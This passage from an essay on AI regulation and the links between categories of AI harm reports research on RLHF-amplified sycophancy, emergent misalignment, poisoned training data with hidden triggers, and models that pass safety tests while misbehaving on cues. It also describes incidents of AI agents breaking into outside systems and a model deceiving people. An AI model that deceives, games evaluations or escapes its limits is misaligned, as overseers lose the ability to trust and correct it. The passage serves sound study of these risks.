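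The AI Office can step in if it disagrees. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

Fines of this size could correct part of the weakness in liability. In the invented case of a loss of control, the precaution cost $1 billion, but avoiding lawsuits made it worth only $50 million to the company. If the company had a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum fine for skipping a required precaution would be $1.2 billion, whether or not a catastrophe followed. Together with the prospect of lawsuits, the fine would change the company's decision only if the chance of paying it in full were above about 79%.

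The AI Office may struggle to make punishment that likely. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The code's drafters had wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

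Enforcement has begun gently. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Britain's change of name

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley Park summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute focuses on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It gained a new team to work on these crimes with the Home Office.

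Britain continued to address AGI risks after it renamed the institute. Ten days after the change, a ministerial statement in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) said that danger might come from the models themselves and that the institute was critical to dealing with it. The institute later did this kind of work when it tested an Anthropic model that deceived real people.

Ministers also said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. This is plausible, since the government had already chosen misuse and loss of control as the subjects of the 2023 summit. The exclusion of bias therefore mostly made an existing policy public.

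The ministerial statement assigns bias to other parts of the same department. One programme, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, supports new ways of reducing discrimination, and another promotes methods for checking that AI systems are trustworthy. These may produce useful tools, but the arrangement is lopsided because neither programme routinely tests important models for bias the way the institute tests them for dangerous abilities. Keeping the two jobs apart would still be reasonable, because testing whether a model can help make a virus and testing whether it favours certain names require different experts.

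The institute also cannot compel anyone. It has skilled staff and access to models through agreements with developers, but no regulations to enforce. If it found a serious danger, it could warn the company and the government, but ministers would have to find some other legal power to stop the release.

### The United States

The main federal measure is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

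The order tells agencies to develop secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the models with other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out using this arrangement to create a compulsory licence. The order does not address bias or accuracy, and its tests do not cover biological weapons or loss of control.

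Much of the rest of the order resembles the resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Agencies must set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defences. Besides acting on developers before harm occurs, the order makes it a priority to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers.

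Events that same month showed that review could become less voluntary. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that the government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. A developer that declined a voluntary review would risk the government stopping it by other means. For a company, this may be worse than a licensing law, under which it would at least know what it had to prove and how long the decision would take.

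States have gone further than the federal government. The law firm Pillsbury notes that California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law therefore places duties on developers both before and after harm occurs, but they don't need permission to release a model.

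Colorado has a law against discrimination by algorithms, which is closer to the EU's rules on high-risk uses. The AI company xAI sued to challenge it, and the US Justice Department intervened in the case. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws. Britain's national government, by contrast, assigned work on bias to a different office.

State attorneys general can still act under older laws. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

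Most of this would be near-term harm because nobody intended it, though a user who got help with violence was misusing the system. Suits by states address one weakness of liability, that many victims never sue. An attorney general can gather complaints from a whole state and has lawyers to pursue them. But the suits come after the injuries, and courts may take years to decide them.

The federal position had not become much firmer by late November, when Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

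### What companies promise to check

A frontier safety framework is a company's written plan for deciding when a model has become dangerous and what to do about it. The EU code requires every developer that signs it to have one, but leading companies had already written their own. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of the same year also covered harmful manipulation and models that might undermine human control.

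These plans deal with misuse and AGI risks, and everyday errors don't reach their thresholds. A chatbot that got one voting deadline in three wrong would not trigger any of them. Companies handle bias and accuracy as part of ordinary product work. They tune their models, publish some test results and form partnerships with suppliers of reliable information. This work can be effective, as the fall in OpenAI's measured bias against Black applicants shows. But companies don't commit in advance to any particular response if a test finds a high error rate. Under the plans for misuse and AGI risks, they commit to adding safeguards or holding a model back if a test goes badly.

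Competition gives companies a reason to improve accuracy, but much less reason to correct bias, because rejected applicants are not their customers. Leaving bias out of the frameworks therefore does more harm than leaving out false information.

The frameworks are also weak in the areas they do cover, because a company can usually rewrite its own plan. The EU code reduces this problem by requiring signatories to record and explain each change and to report to the AI Office, but they still choose their own thresholds.

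### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed giving more of these decisions to an outside body. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision and is funded by the firms it oversees. The AI body would also get most of its money from industry, so that it could afford expert staff and large amounts of computing power. Axios reports that he wants independent experts to hold a majority on its board, and that he hoped it could be running before the end of the year.

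At first, developers would voluntarily submit their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The existing executive order explicitly does not authorize such a requirement, so this stage would presumably need a new law.

The tests Hassabis describes would cover misuse risks, including cyberattacks, biological threats and other high-risk abilities. They would also look for deception and attempts to get round safety restrictions, which bear on AGI risks. His proposals address almost no near-term harms, since even the watermarks he suggests are mainly a defence against deliberate fakes, which are a form of misuse.

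His exemption for models below the frontier makes sense for catastrophic risks, and it spares universities and small companies an expensive review. It would be a poor rule for bias, because a small, old model can reject applicants as unfairly as a new one. The body could add tests for bias later, but they would still miss most of the software in which bias is a concern.

Even for AGI risks, a review before release might come too late. Most of the activity in OpenAI's July break-in came from a research model that the company had no plans to release, so Hassabis's review might never have covered it. The EU code is better designed here because its signatories also promise to assess models during development. Thirty days may also be too short to investigate misbehaviour fully, though perhaps long enough to find a problem without explaining it.

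Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open-weight models beyond any government's control could have today's cyber abilities and far graver biological and nuclear ones. His proposed rules would apply to open models from any country. An American ban could stop companies in the United States from offering such a model to customers, but it couldn't easily stop an individual from downloading a copy that a foreign developer had published.

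### Calls for a coordinated slowdown

If the danger became serious enough, the same body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Semafor connects this idea with "Plan A", a proposal by a group of researchers for international collaboration and a coordinated delay. Under either approach, a careful company would not have to pause alone, which is one reason Anthropic also wants developers to coordinate their pace.

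A body under government supervision has an advantage over a private agreement when companies need to delay their products. Competitors who agreed among themselves to delay might break competition law, and each would have to trust the others to keep their word. With a supervised body, inspectors with access to every company's models could check that each one was complying.

However, Hassabis leaves the hardest questions open: what evidence would trigger a slowdown, how long it would last and what would justify ending it. Developers would be arguing about these questions during an emergency, when each had billions of dollars at stake. An American body would also have no authority over laboratories in China. He hopes the framework will lead to international standards, but governments would have to agree on matters that even the companies' own experts dispute.

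Amodei's plan differs mainly in giving a government agency, similar to the one that certifies aircraft, the power to block unsafe models. A public agency would depend less on the industry, but an industry-funded body could probably hire experts faster and pay them more. Neither plan would give anyone new powers over a biased hiring tool.

### What nobody covers

These institutions leave gaps in protection against several harms, including wrong answers about voting. The EU does not class an ordinary chatbot that misstates a deadline as a high-risk use, and the rules on the most capable models are meant for much larger harms. The chatbot must tell European voters that it is a machine, but this does not assure them that the date is right. In the United States, voters depend on journalists, researchers and the company itself to find the mistake.

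Some capable systems also fall outside the rules for frontier models. A specialised biology model might take far fewer than 10²⁵ calculations to train and score badly on general tests, yet still help somebody make a weapon. Regulators could test models of any size for particular dangerous abilities. But they would have to find such models among the thousands that developers publish, which is a good reason to rely on DNA screening as well.

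No regulator is responsible for mass job loss in this arrangement. The EU code mentions economic security among the risks a developer might consider, but a developer can't reasonably be expected to stop its customers from cutting staff to save money. Hassabis writes that society as a whole must decide what new economic models an age of AGI will need. He is right that technologists shouldn't settle this alone, but that leaves the work to governments, which have so far given their new AI institutions other tasks.

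## How harms in one category feed the others

Governments mostly leave bias and false information to different laws and offices from misuse and AGI risks. That division works best if the categories have little to do with one another, but many researchers think they are closely connected. The claim could mean any of four things, and the evidence for them varies a lot:

- Shared technical causes: the same fault in training leads to harms in several categories. Experiments support this well, though mostly under artificial conditions.
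- Causal chains: present harms weaken society's ability to cope with larger dangers. Some short chains have happened, but nobody has demonstrated a long one.
- Combinations: a person and an AI system each contribute part of a harm. The parts exist, but most of the combinations are still hypothetical.
- Shared institutions: dealing with present harms gives people skills and rules that help with later ones. This is true of some work but not all of it.

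### Flattery learned from approval

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. It arises for the same reason that the boat-racing agent collected targets instead of finishing the race. The model's developers wanted helpful answers, but they could only measure whether people liked the answers.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The formal tests had looked good and the users who tried the update liked it, as might be expected with a model that was too eager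 to please. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human approval makes flattery worse. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with a user's mistake earns one score and every answer that corrects it earns another. Their result then reduces to

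p′ = pw / (pw + 1 − p)

- p is the share of answers that agree with the mistake before this training.
- w is the weight that training gives an agreeing answer, relative to a correcting one.
- p′ is the share of answers that agree with the mistake afterwards.

If a model starts by agreeing 20% of the time and w is 1.5, training raises that to 27%. Doubling the strength of the training squares w, which raises the share to 36%, and doubling the strength again raises it to 56%. A model that starts at 1% reaches only 1.5% when w is 1.5, so training has little flattery to amplify in a model that reliably gets the facts right. If answers that correct the user score higher than answers that agree, w is below 1 and the same training reduces flattery.

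Shapira and colleagues tested how often agreement scores higher than correction. They took questions in which a user states a mistaken belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models, programs trained to predict what people prefer. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the top-scoring answer from increasingly large batches, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

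People's preference for agreement seems to be weaker than this suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, examined three collections of human ratings. In one, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In another, which drew raters from five countries, the gap was only 1.5 percentage points. The preference was also often strongest where the user was right, and agreement in those cases isn't flattery. For mistaken moral claims, it ranged from 23.4 points in favour of agreement to 2.3 points against, depending on the collection.

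The two studies are compatible, since strong training can amplify a slight preference. But flattery has sources other than ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models without further training, and found that putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

Harms that share a cause may still need different fixes. Shapira and colleagues prove that subtracting the right number of points for agreement with false beliefs would stop training from increasing flattery, while changing the model as little as possible. This requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, which is hard even when the facts are known. Nobody has an equivalent detector for a very capable system's plan that no supervisor understands.

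### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model about other subjects, and it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers. None of this was in the training examples. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in unrelated areas.

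The headline rate of misaligned answers was about 20%, but the researchers picked the eight questions behind it afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance, which makes it the fairer figure.

Two comparisons suggested that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but the user had asked for it for educational purposes. The second comparison is now less clear, because Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, trained on the educational version, also gave misaligned answers if the question mentioned an educational purpose.

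The effect also appears after training on material other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced it by training models on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. Correct advice on the same subjects did not produce it. When they asked a model trained on bad car maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers 27–35% of the time after training on medical, financial or sports material.

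Wang and colleagues also found a possible explanation in the models' internal activity. One pattern, which they call a "toxic persona", appeared in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the retrained models. A model trained on much fiction and argument has presumably already learned how malicious characters talk. Training may produce bad car advice more easily by strengthening that whole pattern than by teaching each wrong answer separately.

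*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful study of the link between the categories because it measured several kinds of harm at once. The researchers retrained eight open-weight models on each of 13 harmful datasets and tracked eight behaviours, excluding test questions on the subject of the training. They scored the change in each behaviour, with 0 meaning no change and 1 meaning the worst possible rate. A model that misbehaved 20% of the time before training and 60% afterwards would score 0.5, because its rate rose halfway from 20% to 100%.

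The table gives average scores for the two most affected models and the two least affected. The match between behaviours and categories is approximate.

| Behaviour | Nearest category | Ministral-3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Near-term harms | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Flattery | Near-term harms | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Discrimination | Near-term harms | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
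| Dangerous content | Misuse | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Misuse | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Deception | AGI risks | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Hostility to humanity | AGI risks | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

In the two most affected models, the same training made all of these behaviours worse. Of the 13 datasets, the one that taught flattery raised the other behaviours by an average of 0.33 across the eight models, and the one that taught invented facts raised them by 0.31. This is the best evidence so far that a fault from the near-term category can spread to the others. Models trained on good answers to the same questions barely changed, so the questions did not cause the increases.

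The two newest models were the least affected, but Domingues and colleagues suspect that their training method reached less of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual internal structure. Ministral-3-14B also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its invented facts may reflect lost knowledge. The researchers did only one training run for each combination of model and dataset.

Researchers also disagree about which models are vulnerable. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and found a consistent effect in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found large effects in much smaller models and no clear relationship with size. The training material probably explains part of the difference, because insecure code was also one of the datasets that produced weaker effects in the Domingues study.

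Developers may be able to avoid much of the problem by stopping training earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that a model usually learned its task before it became misaligned elsewhere. In the seven training runs where the effect appeared, the last safe copy had learned 93% of the task on average.

It is less clear how often any of this happens in ordinary training. Most of these experiments used concentrated sets of bad examples written by another AI model. When Wang and colleagues used text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the retrained model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Cheating on real coding tasks didn't cause broad misalignment, although it did make a model more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in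 an RL-Only Setting* describes another model that learned to cheat without becoming worse in general. It also cites an Anthropic experiment that did produce strong misalignment in the company's real training environments, and nobody has yet explained why the results differ.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much research on deception, flattery and emergent misalignment is too weak to support decisions about regulating or releasing models. This criticism is fair for the early studies, which relied on a handful of questions, but it applies less to the finding that narrow training can have broad effects, which several teams have now reproduced with proper comparisons. A company that retrains a model for customer service should therefore also test how the model behaves on unrelated tasks.

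### Whether present harms could add up to a catastrophe

Harms may be connected through their effects on society as well as through technical causes inside a model. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. On the "decisive" hypothesis, the catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

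Even without AGI, for example, false information might leave a country's people distrustful of health officials while repeated cyberattacks left its hospitals short of money and working computers. A moderately severe epidemic that the country would have withstood ten years earlier could then do serious damage.

In 2022, Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen made the related suggestion that existing AI systems could act as "existential risk factors", which raise the probability of catastrophes with other causes, such as a nuclear war. This claim is easier to accept than the claim that small harms could cause a collapse by themselves, because a risk factor only has to make another disaster more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly expect that severe malicious use could destabilise society and so make other risks more likely.

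If any of this is right, the usual way of separating the categories is misleading. Kasirzadeh points out that people generally distinguish existential risks from social ones by how far the damage spreads and whether society can recover. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton drew this line in 2023, when he said that the ethical problems the researcher Timnit Gebru had raised were not as "existentially serious" as his own concerns. On the accumulative view, harms that are each local and recoverable could still contribute to widespread damage from which society cannot recover.

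It is hard to show that such a chain is real. Chin argues that accounts of AI catastrophe seldom explain, step by step, how today's systems would lead to one, and proposes mapping each path from the source of the danger to the final harm. Such a map makes the assumptions visible, but each step still needs evidence.

A chain of effects usually gets weaker as it gets longer. Suppose wrong answers from chatbots lowered trust in officials by 2 percentage points, and each point of lost trust meant that 0.3% fewer people followed instructions in an emergency. In total, 0.6% fewer people would follow instructions, which is worth preventing but far from a collapse.

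Feedback could make the effect much larger. People who trust officials less might turn to worse sources of information, which would lower their trust further. If each round added half as much as the one before, the total effect would be double the original. If each round added 90% as much, the total would be ten times the original, and at 100% it would keep growing until something else stopped it. The accumulative hypothesis therefore depends largely on how strong such feedback is, or on whether society has tipping points, as a bank does when enough customers start withdrawing their money. Kasirzadeh discusses how researchers might set critical thresholds but leaves assessing particular values to other work. Until someone estimates those values, almost any bad news could be counted as support for the hypothesis.

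Researchers could test individual links, for example by comparing regions where people began using an AI system early with similar regions where they began later, and checking whether trust fell only after the system arrived. They would get stronger evidence by removing the harm, such as by correcting a chatbot's election answers, and seeing whether trust recovered. They should also look for effects in the opposite direction, because small harms sometimes lead people to build better defences. Years of spam led to good spam filters, and a series of disruptions could similarly leave a society stronger.

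The direct link between insecure software and AI systems escaping their limits is much better established, because OpenAI's agents reached the internet through insecure software in 2026.

### When people and systems combine

Some harms require both a malicious person and a faulty or uncontrolled system. For example, a thief might copy a model whose values are slightly wrong. The developer can monitor its own copy and switch it off, but not the thief's. The fault in the stolen copy may then go unmanaged, since the thief may know and care little about the model. Competition makes such theft more likely if a company racing its rivals spends less on security. In 2023, Amodei asked Congress to impose strict cybersecurity standards on how developers store frontier models. Such standards would reduce both misuse and AGI risks.

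A person might also release a dangerous system on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues list the deliberate spread of uncontrolled agents as a form of malicious use. They cite Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world. In 1995 it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800.

Only one person or group has to release such a system. If 100 groups had one and each had an independent 1% chance of releasing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%. The same arithmetic applies to well-meaning people who misjudge the danger, so the most reckless group may decide the outcome for everybody.

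Somebody could even create the misalignment by secretly adding harmful examples to a company's training data. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and found that a small share of it could leave a hidden fault. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the instructions asked for each answer as Python code. Even 5% insecure code had some effect. But the researchers controlled all of a small dataset, and an outsider would find it far harder to supply 5% of the data that a large company uses.

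A misaligned system that recruits a criminal, an example from Shah and colleagues, is the combination with the least evidence. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, a model deceived real people under false identities, so part of this is already possible. Finding an accomplice who understands the plan and keeps it secret is considerably harder. None of the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved such an accomplice.

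### When practice on present harms carries over

Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that it might be best to approach long-term risks "indirectly by addressing more imminent risks that serve as practice for them". For example, Anthropic was trying out a scheme in which laboratories told one another about risks they had found and ways to reduce them. They would start with short-term risks while looking ahead to later ones. Amodei also wanted the government to pay for research on how to test AI systems, because that science was far less developed than the science of testing aircraft.

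Much of this work carries over to other categories. People who can write a fair test for bias know how to choose questions in advance, include a comparison group and check that the graders agree. The early studies of emergent misalignment would have been better with more of these practices. A system for reporting incidents is useful for both a false voting deadline and a break-in, because staff need much the same skills to collect reports, protect the people who make them and warn other companies.

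OpenAI's trouble with flattery gave it this kind of practice. Before the launch, some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the numbers looked good. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as invented facts and deception as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was human judgement. It did not say what error rate would block a launch.

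OpenAI seems to have learned the lesson only partly, because just over a year later its staff let the agents' test continue after an alarm. Different people may well have made the two decisions. Experience helps an organisation only if the people who make the next decision know about it, so written rules and trained staff matter as much as the experience.

Practice is less useful when there is no time to correct a mistake. OpenAI discovered its model's flattery and started restoring the old version within a few days, but developers might not have that long with a system that has escaped control.

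An audit can also mislead people if a system behaves differently when tested. A hiring tool processes an auditor's application like any other, so its answers in an audit are a fair guide to its answers in use. Dubiński and colleagues showed that a test can be a poor guide even when the model has no intention to deceive. They trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, a fifth of which were for fish. Every fish dish contained poison, and every other dish was safe. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

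Further training may hide such a fault without removing it. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. But when Dubiński and colleagues gave models trained on insecure code up to 10,000 good examples, the models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a question looked like a programming task. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was solved.

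These models had only learned to connect bad behaviour with certain cues, and a tester who guesses the cue can expose them. A system that recognised tests and behaved well to pass them would be much harder to expose, because it might recognise the next test too. Years of successful audits of simpler software could then lead regulators to trust a pass more than they should.

Methods that don't depend on a model's answers are better practice for that problem. The internal pattern that Wang and colleagues found sometimes showed that training was going wrong before the model's answers did. Researchers can develop such methods on today's faults, which are harmless enough to study, but they can't be sure the methods will work on a system that has a reason to hide its faults.

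### Remedies that get in each other's way

A remedy for harms in one category can make harms in another worse. The dispute over open-weight models is partly about this problem, because releasing a model's weights lets anyone test it for bias but also remove its safeguards.

Open models also help research on AGI risks. Domingues and colleagues ran their whole study on open-weight models. Schreiber and Goldstein could find the moment when open models became misaligned, but not when GPT-4o did, because they had no access to copies from partway through its training. Giving vetted researchers deeper access to closed models is a compromise that preserves much of the benefit with less risk of misuse, as long as the company can't pick only friendly researchers.

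Monitoring for abuse takes some privacy from honest users, and when abuse is rare, most of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. Suppose 100 of a company's million users are dangerous, and a monitor flags 99% of them but also 1% of everyone else. It will flag 99 dangerous people and about 10,000 innocent ones. If employees then read all the flagged conversations, roughly 99% of the people whose privacy they invade will be innocent. A more accurate monitor reduces this harm, as does having employees read only the part of a conversation that triggered the flag.

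Privacy and safety don't always conflict, though. User profiles make models more likely to agree with users' mistakes, so a company that stored less about its users could give them both more privacy and more honest answers. But it would also have fewer records for detecting fraud spread over many conversations.

Training chatbots to be kinder can make them less willing to correct people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI grader that rewarded qualities such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than it did when the grader played those qualities down. The researchers had chosen qualities they thought likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen qualities increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Developers who reward kindness should test whether it makes their models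 flatter users, though it doesn't necessarily do so.

Stricter refusals reduce misuse and some false statements, but they can burden some groups more than others, as the gap between Spanish and English in the 2026 election test suggests. Even small differences add up for frequent users. If a filter wrongly blocked 1% of harmless questions in one language and 5% in another, someone who asked 20 harmless questions a day would have an 18% chance of being wrongly refused at least once on any given day in the first language and a 64% chance in the second.

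Developers can find such differences by comparing refusal rates across languages before they tighten a filter. They are more likely to do so if somebody is responsible for both problems, because a team judged only on how many dangerous requests get through has little reason to count the harmless ones it blocks.

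## Whether attention to one category takes away from the others

A team responsible for only one kind of harm may neglect the others. Many researchers think society is making the same mistake on a larger scale by worrying that AI will wipe out humanity while people are already suffering from the AI we have. Others fear the reverse, that attention to everyday harms will use up the time needed to prepare for far worse ones. Researchers have tested only parts of the factual claim that these concerns compete, though both sides tend to treat it as obvious.

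### The distraction argument

The argument that talk of future AI risks distracts from present harms spread in spring 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, answered that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that use automated systems. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. In PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the research institute where Timnit Gebru works, called the warnings self-serving hype that distracted the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today". That June, an editorial in *Nature* also urged people to stop talking about a future doomsday.

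The argument can hold even if AGI risks are real. It requires only that attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited, that stories about extinction attract more of them than they deserve, and that present harms lose some of what they would otherwise have received. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* suggests this could happen because people take cues from one another about what to attend to, so a whole society can end up concentrating on one subject. The people who lose most are those whom today's systems already harm. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this "deferred justice", because fairness has to wait until a speculative danger has been dealt with.

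Warnings from the industry became stronger in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke of serious danger and called for slower development. Sauvik Das, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said in ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) that media hype about existential risk was out of proportion to the risk's likelihood. He may be right, but he is assuming that we know roughly how likely it is.

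Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made a more careful version of the argument in November. In an interview for *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), Mollick accepted that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but said there were "1,000 other things" to worry about that were already going to happen, including the effect on jobs. Mollick feared that a panic about extinction would leave no room to discuss them, and said governments could be encouraging companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them.

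Some critics add that the fear benefits large AI companies. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that stories of catastrophe can build support for strict licences and expensive safety procedures, which established laboratories can afford more easily than smaller competitors. This worry is reasonable, but it is separate from the objection about distraction. A licence could favour large firms without distracting anybody from bias, and a sincere warning from a scientist with no commercial interest could still be a distraction.

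### The mirror claim

Attention to present harms could also displace preparation for larger ones. Biased hiring tools already harm applicants and lead to lawsuits and news stories, while no disaster has yet come from losing control of an AI system. Legislators can therefore always find something more urgent to do and put off preparing until it is too late.

The philosopher Price (2024) comes close to this position in *Big bang, low bar*, arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. For example, a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all eight billion people means 80,000 expected deaths, far more than an accident that is sure to kill 1,000.

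Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For a danger to the whole species, Price suggests a much stricter upper limit of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, based on commercial aviation.

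One objection is that anyone could use this principle to demand attention by inventing a terrible enough story. Price replies that the probabilities AI scientists give are far from tiny. Those estimates are a good reason to take the danger seriously, but they don't settle how much a government should spend on it, and people like Narayanan and Kapoor distrust them. Price also argues that good regulation has to deal with present harms as well as AGI risks. So the principle supports giving AGI risks some attention even if they are unlikely, but not giving them most of it.

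### What there is to compete for

Public concern, research effort and political time are limited in different ways. A person who starts to worry about extinction doesn't have to worry less about losing a job. A researcher can write only a limited number of papers, though new money can bring in more researchers. A parliament has a fixed number of hours this year and has to divide them between AI and other subjects, such as taxes and hospitals.

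The answer also depends on whether people measure the share of attention or the amount. Suppose a newspaper prints ten articles a week about AI, nine of them about present harms. Warnings of extinction then make AI a bigger story, and the paper starts printing 20 a week, ten on extinction and ten on present harms. The share about present harms has fallen from 90% to 50%, but the number has risen from nine to ten. If the paper had kept to ten articles in total, five about extinction would have left only five about present harms. The distraction argument therefore holds in this example only if the total number of articles stays fixed.

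### What happens to public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Each person read either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions, about existential threats, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

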